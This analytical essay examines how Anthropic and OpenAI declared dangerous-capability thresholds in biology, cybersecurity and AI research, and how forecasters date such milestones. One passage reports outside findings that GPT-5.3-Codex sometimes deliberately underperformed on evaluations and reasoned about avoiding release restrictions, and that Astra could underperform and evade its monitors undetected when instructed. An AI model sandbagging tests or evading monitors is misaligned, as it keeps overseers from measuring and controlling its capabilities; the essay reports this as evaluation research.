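Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for ASL-3 if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this assistance against the tools available in 2023 and focused its own tests on biology. The table shows the main results.

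| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable risk if aided people score at most 2.8 times as high as unaided people | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | Expert level on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
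| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The ratio of about 2.5 was below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, but the company thought it was too close to that limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

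This caution was justified because the groups were small. Anthropic gives a spread of plus or minus 13 points around both averages. If these are standard deviations, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.6. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, gives about 1.1 to 2.5, entirely below the threshold.

The trial's maximum score was also below Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk. That threshold was five times the unaided score of 25%, or 125%, and even perfect plans would have scored only 100%. The trial could therefore show that the risk was acceptable, but its main measure could not show that the risk was high.

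Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one of the long virology tasks and between the rule-out and rule-in lines on the other. The scores count a model's best results over five attempts, so it could score 72% on the second task even if each attempt succeeded only about 22% of the time. This is a sensible way to measure misuse because a determined person can keep trying, but a novice would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

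Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the same tasks, so its scores did not rule out the threshold either. Anthropic considered the numerical cutoffs but still kept the model at ASL-2, citing its weaker result in the uplift trial and the red-teamers' opinion.

The red-teamers reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. All participants in the uplift trial also had critical failures in their plans. Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out" the need for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level.

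Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. But test results were not the only reason for the decision on Opus 4. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready before it needed them and to start improving them early. Opus 4 might well have received the same label with somewhat lower scores, so the date of the label is a poor guide to when models gained the capability.

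The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections. It also paid outside researchers to report such jailbreaks and let vetted users apply for exemptions.

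Other measures protected the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it without safeguards. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. It said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its "High" threshold. It treated the model as High anyway, because its previous models had been "on the cusp" and several small improvements could together take the new one past the threshold.

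This argument is right that a company that compares each model only with the one before may never see a step large enough to count as crossing the threshold. But it doesn't show where the threshold is, so OpenAI could have applied much the same reasoning to o3, which it released that April, or waited for the next model.

The test results did not show where the biology threshold lies. On multiple-choice questions about hard-to-find practical knowledge, the models OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but not the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%. On 108 written-answer questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models but below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.

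The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a clearer improvement. It chose ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Choosing questions this way is useful for finding new abilities but not for measuring them, because a model only as capable as o3 overall could score higher just by making different mistakes.

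OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse. They thought it could help graduate students and researchers from other fields considerably, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. The model also gave some wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The threshold is about novices, so these opinions support OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence.

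Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is what the High threshold means, but OpenAI had not established that the model met it.

OpenAI's own wording has also become looser. The company repeated the full caveat for GPT-5 in August 2025. But in February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said OpenAI was "treating" the model as High in biology, like others in the series, and applying the same safeguards as for other "models that reach this designation". A reader who started with that card could easily assume that an earlier test had shown one of those models to be over the threshold.

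### The Virology Capabilities Test

Both companies' assessments included versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which AI has a clear lead over experts. SecureBio's questions are about fixing problems in laboratory work, and many include an image. In the recommended format, a model must select every correct statement and no others. Experts averaged 22.1%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give scores of 35% for OpenAI's o1 and 44% for o3.

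The experts each answered only part of the test, in question sets specific to each expert, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent AI model. If the sets matched their specialities, that should have helped them, so it does not explain why the models did better. But 22.1% is the experts' average and doesn't show how the best virologist would do.

The scoring also makes the lead look larger than it would in a test with partial credit. Suppose each question has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, with independent mistakes. That person gets the whole question right only 22% of the time. Someone who judges 85% of the statements correctly gets 44% of the questions right, which is double the score for an 11-point difference in accuracy.

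Changing a test's format can also hide progress. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier version of the test in which the model picks a single answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. Reed and colleagues suggest that this version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models.

The expert score varies between reports too. OpenAI gave an average human score of 40% for its 350 virology questions in July 2025, but a median expert score of 22.1% in February 2026. The answer format probably explains most of that difference. The Beam researchers left out 172 of 279 questions because they required images. Comparing VCT scores across companies therefore requires checking which questions and format each one used.

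The companies have not treated outscoring experts as proof that a model is dangerous. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already scored above the VCT expert average, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beat the 40% human score, but OpenAI did not classify it as High.

They had good reason to be careful, because the VCT measures knowledge that could help with misuse, whereas a person in a laboratory also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and that some of the experts it surveyed thought others overstated the barrier. The VCT scores make it likely that models give better written answers than a typical virologist on this kind of question, but they can't settle that disagreement because they don't show how often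 a novice with a model would succeed at the bench.

Even on written tests, models do not always beat experts. In February 2026, every model OpenAI compared still scored below the median scientist on the written-answer protocol questions, though all of them beat the median expert in virology.

### What companies disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. A company should describe the human baseline, state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and say whether it chose those scores before running the test. It should also explain how it tried to get the best performance from the model, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the interpretation. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the company can show them to an independent body, which then vouches for them.

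Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even counting partial matches, the Opus 4 report met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any single test, and the Gemini report no more than five of 19. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they had not ignored an agreed standard. The researchers sent the companies their assessments for comment.

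Google DeepMind compared Gemini's results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the published expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They point out that their virology comparison is flawed because the human score came from a harder format of the test than Gemini's did.

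None of the three reports included concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. This matters most for a precautionary classification, which a company adopts because the evidence is unclear. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell what result would persuade it to. Without such conditions, a provisional label can last indefinitely, and people may forget that it was provisional.

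The STREAM standard covers only whether readers have enough information to judge, so a company could follow it perfectly and still have poor tests or release a dangerous model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. In December 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, its latest coding model, did not reach High, but expected models to reach it soon.

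To assess its next coding model, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It used one test for each skill. OpenAI treated failure on any test as evidence that a model was below the High threshold, but considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching that threshold because the tests were easier than attacks on well-defended systems.

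GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. This removed OpenAI's usual reason for ruling out High but did not prove that the model had reached it. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain that the model had these capabilities.

The improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex was uneven:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level security puzzles | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
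| Finding and using flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated attacks on a network | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI used the web-application test to measure consistency, the skill in which it said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short. The test ran 34 tasks three times each, so a three-point gain is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which is well within the range of chance. If this gain was why the model reached the threshold, GPT-5.2-Codex could have reached it too with slightly better luck.

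The gain on simulated networks is more convincing. In one of the new scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex completed the attack unaided, while earlier models had managed it only when OpenAI gave them key technical details. But a model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time. Real attackers can also retry, though each failure gives defenders another chance to notice them. OpenAI acknowledged that its scenarios lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

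Irregular, an outside security company, found less of a change. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of complex, multi-stage attacks. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well in the three other categories, although Irregular ran it with different software. Together, the results fit OpenAI's cautious wording better than a claim that the model had reached High.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The same article reported the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A forecaster who relied on Altman's post would record a capability milestone on 5 February 2026, rather than only the change of safeguards described in the system card.

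In practice, the change meant that OpenAI monitored conversations for dangerous activity, tracked suspicious accounts over time and sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. People who often used the model for sensitive security work had to verify their identity to keep full access. Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers, so a false alarm could slow legitimate work.

### Astra, August to September 2026

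On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

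While still uncertain, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all use of it as an agent.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but the test could not measure skill beyond a perfect score, and the model might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

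In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This demonstrates the capability in a way that a written test cannot, because the targets were real software and an attack either works or doesn't. OpenAI based its conclusion on Astra doing what the threshold describes, though the conclusion still involved some judgement because the published examples are too few to establish the "many" systems in the company's definition.

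The wording changed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, which calls Astra the company's first model "to reach the Critical level" of cybersecurity capability and does not say that OpenAI was merely treating it that way.

OpenAI has kept the more tentative phrase for much longer in biology than in cybersecurity. In July 2026, a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still described the company as "treating" its new models as High. One likely reason is that testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, but they can't let a novice build a real biological weapon. Safer laboratory trials could provide better evidence, and Anthropic has funded longer studies of hands-on skill, but these would still be proxies for building a weapon.

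Ruling a threshold out may also become harder, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on tests and evade its monitors, Astra was able to do so undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra generally behaved this way without such instructions. Hidden underperformance could not have produced the working attacks that put Astra over the threshold, but it could lead evaluators to rule out a threshold that a model has in fact reached.

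## Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2026: declared met on expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold.

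With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had treated a threshold as reached because its tests could not rule it out. This time it relied on a forecast. An outside evaluation organisation, METR, had also estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is roughly the threshold.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Companies watch for AI that speeds up AI research because it could bring every other danger sooner. In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds, the first for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and the second for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress.

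Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the current threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
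- It must be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met before any doubling has happened, so the date of the declaration can't be taken as the date of the doubling. Declaring early makes sense for safety, since strong security takes a long time to build and a company that waited for a clear measurement might start too late.

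Anthropic defines double the rate as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate needs a gain of about 81.

If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve by the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3³) in one year. Anthropic therefore warns in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

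### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people asked thought it could. A model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace the whole staff either, so a reliable "no" would have been good evidence against full automation.

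The answers were less reliable than that summary suggests. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question again, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

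Following up only with the five people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, since nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "<50% chance". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

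METR also thought the survey's wording could encourage low answers. Employees read in the introduction that the survey would help rule the next safety level in or out, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its earlier trials with software developers, METR was already sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

Even a perfect survey that ruled out full automation would not have ruled out AI greatly speeding up research. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction.

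METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic was probably right, but its survey did not establish that the risk was very low, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

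Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication under the terms of this early trial of outside reviewing. It did not, and it redacted nothing.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question had changed from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Anthropic wrote in its new risk report that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company still considered the most serious harms unlikely, but more likely than it had in its previous report.

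In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, using numbers in the private version.

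Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic publicly gave a plain "no", which matched its central estimate, but privately considered "yes" plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that seems right.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". If they had, they crossed it nearly four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

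### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to do the study and that METR is funded by donations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

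From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw far more than outsiders normally do, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

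The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The method resembles Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of some of the players. A model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, and not every model has to take every benchmark. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

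To look for acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. They then divide the later slope by the earlier one:

acceleration = (points gained per month after the date) / (points gained per month before it)

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The table shows how the result varied.

| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
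|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These figures make a real acceleration likely, but they don't settle whether it was at least twofold. If 1.9 is the median and the uncertainty is spread smoothly across the interval, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. That calculation ignores the choice of analysis, which shifts the estimate over a wider range than the statistical interval covers.

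One such choice is which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had recently estimated about 1.7 and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. With only public models included, the data could show a single jump in the spring followed by progress at the old rate.

The 1.4 figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" and does not specify whether this means Anthropic's models or the whole field's. If it means the whole field's, the more relevant number is 1.4, which is well short of a doubling.

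METR's comparison also differs from the policy's, which requires double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without much help from AI. Some stretch before October 2025 may have been faster than the average, which would make the threshold harder to meet. But AI was probably already helping a little by 2025, and the earlier rate would have been lower without that help, which would make the threshold easier to meet.

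### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else for about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, although other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI's share be plausibly substantial, so 80% would easily meet the second condition.

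Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Computing power is growing at its usual rate, so algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Anthropic's own example gives three.
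2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so algorithms that improve two to three times as fast need four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the pace up for several months, the increase in labour might have to be about tenfold.

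Anthropic's employees informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra found this surprisingly close to her own figure, which she called very uncertain. The agreement is only weak support for her figure, because METR had warned in May that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. If labour matters less than Cotra assumed, the required increase would be much larger.

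Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, so the published evidence is also consistent with a substantial acceleration that had not yet reached a doubling.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could share those conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

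Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a commercial reason but also a plausible safety reason, since competitors could use the details to speed up their own AI research.

The redactions matter most for the policy's second condition. Outsiders can at least argue about the index, but Cotra notes that the public version omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

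Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, since METR saw the rest and relied on it. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. The public therefore has an informed outside opinion that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but only part of the evidence for it.

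### The filings of November

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November. In it, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded it and was still evaluating the data.

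METR's assessment followed on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment the next day, it announced that it had now met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. "Dramatic acceleration" describes the pace of a research programme rather than a property of any one model, so testing Mythos 5.2 alone could not have shown whether the threshold was met.

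METR's measurement covers the previous year and well-specified tasks, and its central estimate is close to the threshold. Anthropic's forecast concerns models that did not yet exist on 10 November, and people will be able to check it as those models appear. The declaration was a policy decision and could turn out to be sensible even if the forecast is wrong, because a company that is 60% confident of a doubling has good reason to prepare for it.

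Anthropic also cited its overall rate of progress, so the forecast had some measurement behind it and the declaration was better supported than a pure guess. Anthropic could perhaps have claimed an observed doubling, as Cotra did, but it chose the weaker claim, which its evidence supported better.

The decision affects Anthropic's plans, because its policy for AI at this level calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. The company also lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but it does not commit to adopting them on its own.

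Some of these rules are hard to apply to a threshold met on expectation. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic expects only future models to cross it, then the rule, read literally, doesn't require a review for any current model. Another commitment avoids this problem by covering imminent models too. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has developed, or "will imminently develop", a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so.

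Anthropic had mixed incentives. 杨 notes that the disclosures supported the company's claim to a technical lead while warning investors that safety constraints could slow its business. A company gains little commercially by announcing that its model might help make biological weapons, but it may look more valuable if it announces that AI is speeding up its research. But a company can also face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus, so it has reason to avoid both exaggerations and omissions. METR's assessment appeared between the two filings and may have prompted the stronger wording.

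### When tasks outrun human timing

Anthropic turned to a staff survey in February because most of its tests had become too easy for its models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has the same problem. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time.

METR has people do a set of tasks and records their times. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. The usual analysis assumes that a system's chance of success falls smoothly as the human time gets longer, which can be written as

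P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the system's time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

To estimate a system's time horizon h well, researchers need tasks both shorter and longer than h. If a system completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few longest ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about two years of progress at that pace, so researchers could hardly tell from it whether progress had recently sped up.

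The obvious solution, adding longer tasks, requires timing people on them. If each task takes a skilled engineer a month, or about 160 hours, timing three engineers on each of 50 tasks would take 24,000 hours, roughly 12 years of full-time work. By the time they finished, the models would have changed. Some engineers would also give up, and the times of those who finished would make the tasks look easier than they were.

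Evaluators therefore estimate many of the longer times. Cotra noted in March that the long tasks in METR's set were more likely to have guessed times than measured ones. Mistakes on individual tasks partly cancel out, but if the estimates for the longest tasks were all twice as long as they should be, the horizon of a system that could do half of them would also be about twice as long as it should be. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, that error alone would look like more than six months of progress.

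Even when task times are accurate, difficulty for AI may not rise evenly with them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 minutes and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

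This matters for measuring acceleration, because a system that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up in the flat stretch and slow down after it. The best models are now far beyond 30 minutes, but researchers have too few very long tasks to know whether there is another flat stretch ahead. Fithian recommends checking for one as benchmarks add longer tasks.

On 20 November METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended work.

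Some of the open-ended tasks rely on human judgement instead of timing. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing useful tests is part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result is evidence that the models could not yet replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Replacing the whole staff is the other way to meet the threshold. The result does not contradict METR's estimate of doubled progress, which was about well-specified tasks. METR's update also covered only public models, while Anthropic's researchers have access to newer ones.

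## What the cases share and how forecasters should record them

The awards described so far had different causes, but in each case somebody treated a question as settled before a fair test against the best humans. The table lists the main awards. The last column gives the time until a machine demonstrated superhuman performance. That machine was often not the one that received the award.

| Award | Who made it | Route | What had been shown | Time until a demonstration |
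|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, 1962 | IBM | Weak opponent | One win over Nealey | About 34 years |
| Checkers, 1994 | The match organiser | Forfeit | Six draws with Tinsley | About 2 years, but never against Tinsley |
| Chess, 1997 | IBM | One short match, no rematch | 3.5–2.5 against Kasparov | About 9 years, by other programs |
| Shogi, 2012 | Fujitsu | Retired opponent | One win over Yonenaga | About 5 years |
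| Shogi, 2015 | Information Processing Society of Japan | Absent opponent | A statistical estimate | About 18 months |
| StarCraft II, 2018 | AI Impacts | Favourable conditions | Ten wins over two professionals | None; ranked below the best players in 2019 |
| Dota 2, 2019 | OpenAI | Favourable conditions | 2–0 against the champions, with 17 of 117 heroes | None before OpenAI retired the system |
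| Language tests, 2021 | Microsoft | Low human baseline | A lead of 0.1 to 0.5 points over crowdworkers | None against the best readers |
| Diagnosis, 2025 | Microsoft | Low human baseline | 85.5% against 19.9% for generalists | None against specialists |
| Maths olympiad, 2026 | An investor | Ceiling | A tie with seven students | Same month, but on an open problem |
| Biology, "High", 2025 | OpenAI | No rule-out | Mixed results on written tests | None by July 2026 |
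| Cyber, "Critical", 2026 | OpenAI | No rule-out | Several days of test results | 25 days |
| AI research, 2026 | Anthropic | Forecast | Progress roughly twice as fast as before | Still open |

The gaps run from 25 days to about 34 years, so a forecaster can't correct for default awards by adding a standard delay. The demonstrations also vary in quality. The 18-month gap in shogi ends with a two-game match, which would be weak evidence without Ponanza's earlier wins.

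In ten of the 13 rows, the award came from the organisation that built the system or ran the project. That doesn't make the awards dishonest, since developers usually have the results first, but the people who decide when to stop testing often benefit from stopping.

Many of the original announcements were accurate. Chinook held the title, and OpenAI wrote that it was only treating ChatGPT agent as High. The mistake often came later, when someone reduced the result to a label and a date.

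### How AI Impacts dated checkers and chess

AI Impacts has published estimates of how long AI took to go from beginner to superhuman level at various tasks. The table in its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) ends the "Beginner to superhuman" range in 1994. The text below the table describes Chinook's six draws with Tinsley and concludes only that Chinook "appears to have been close to as good as the best player". That falls short of superhuman, so the table and the text disagree.

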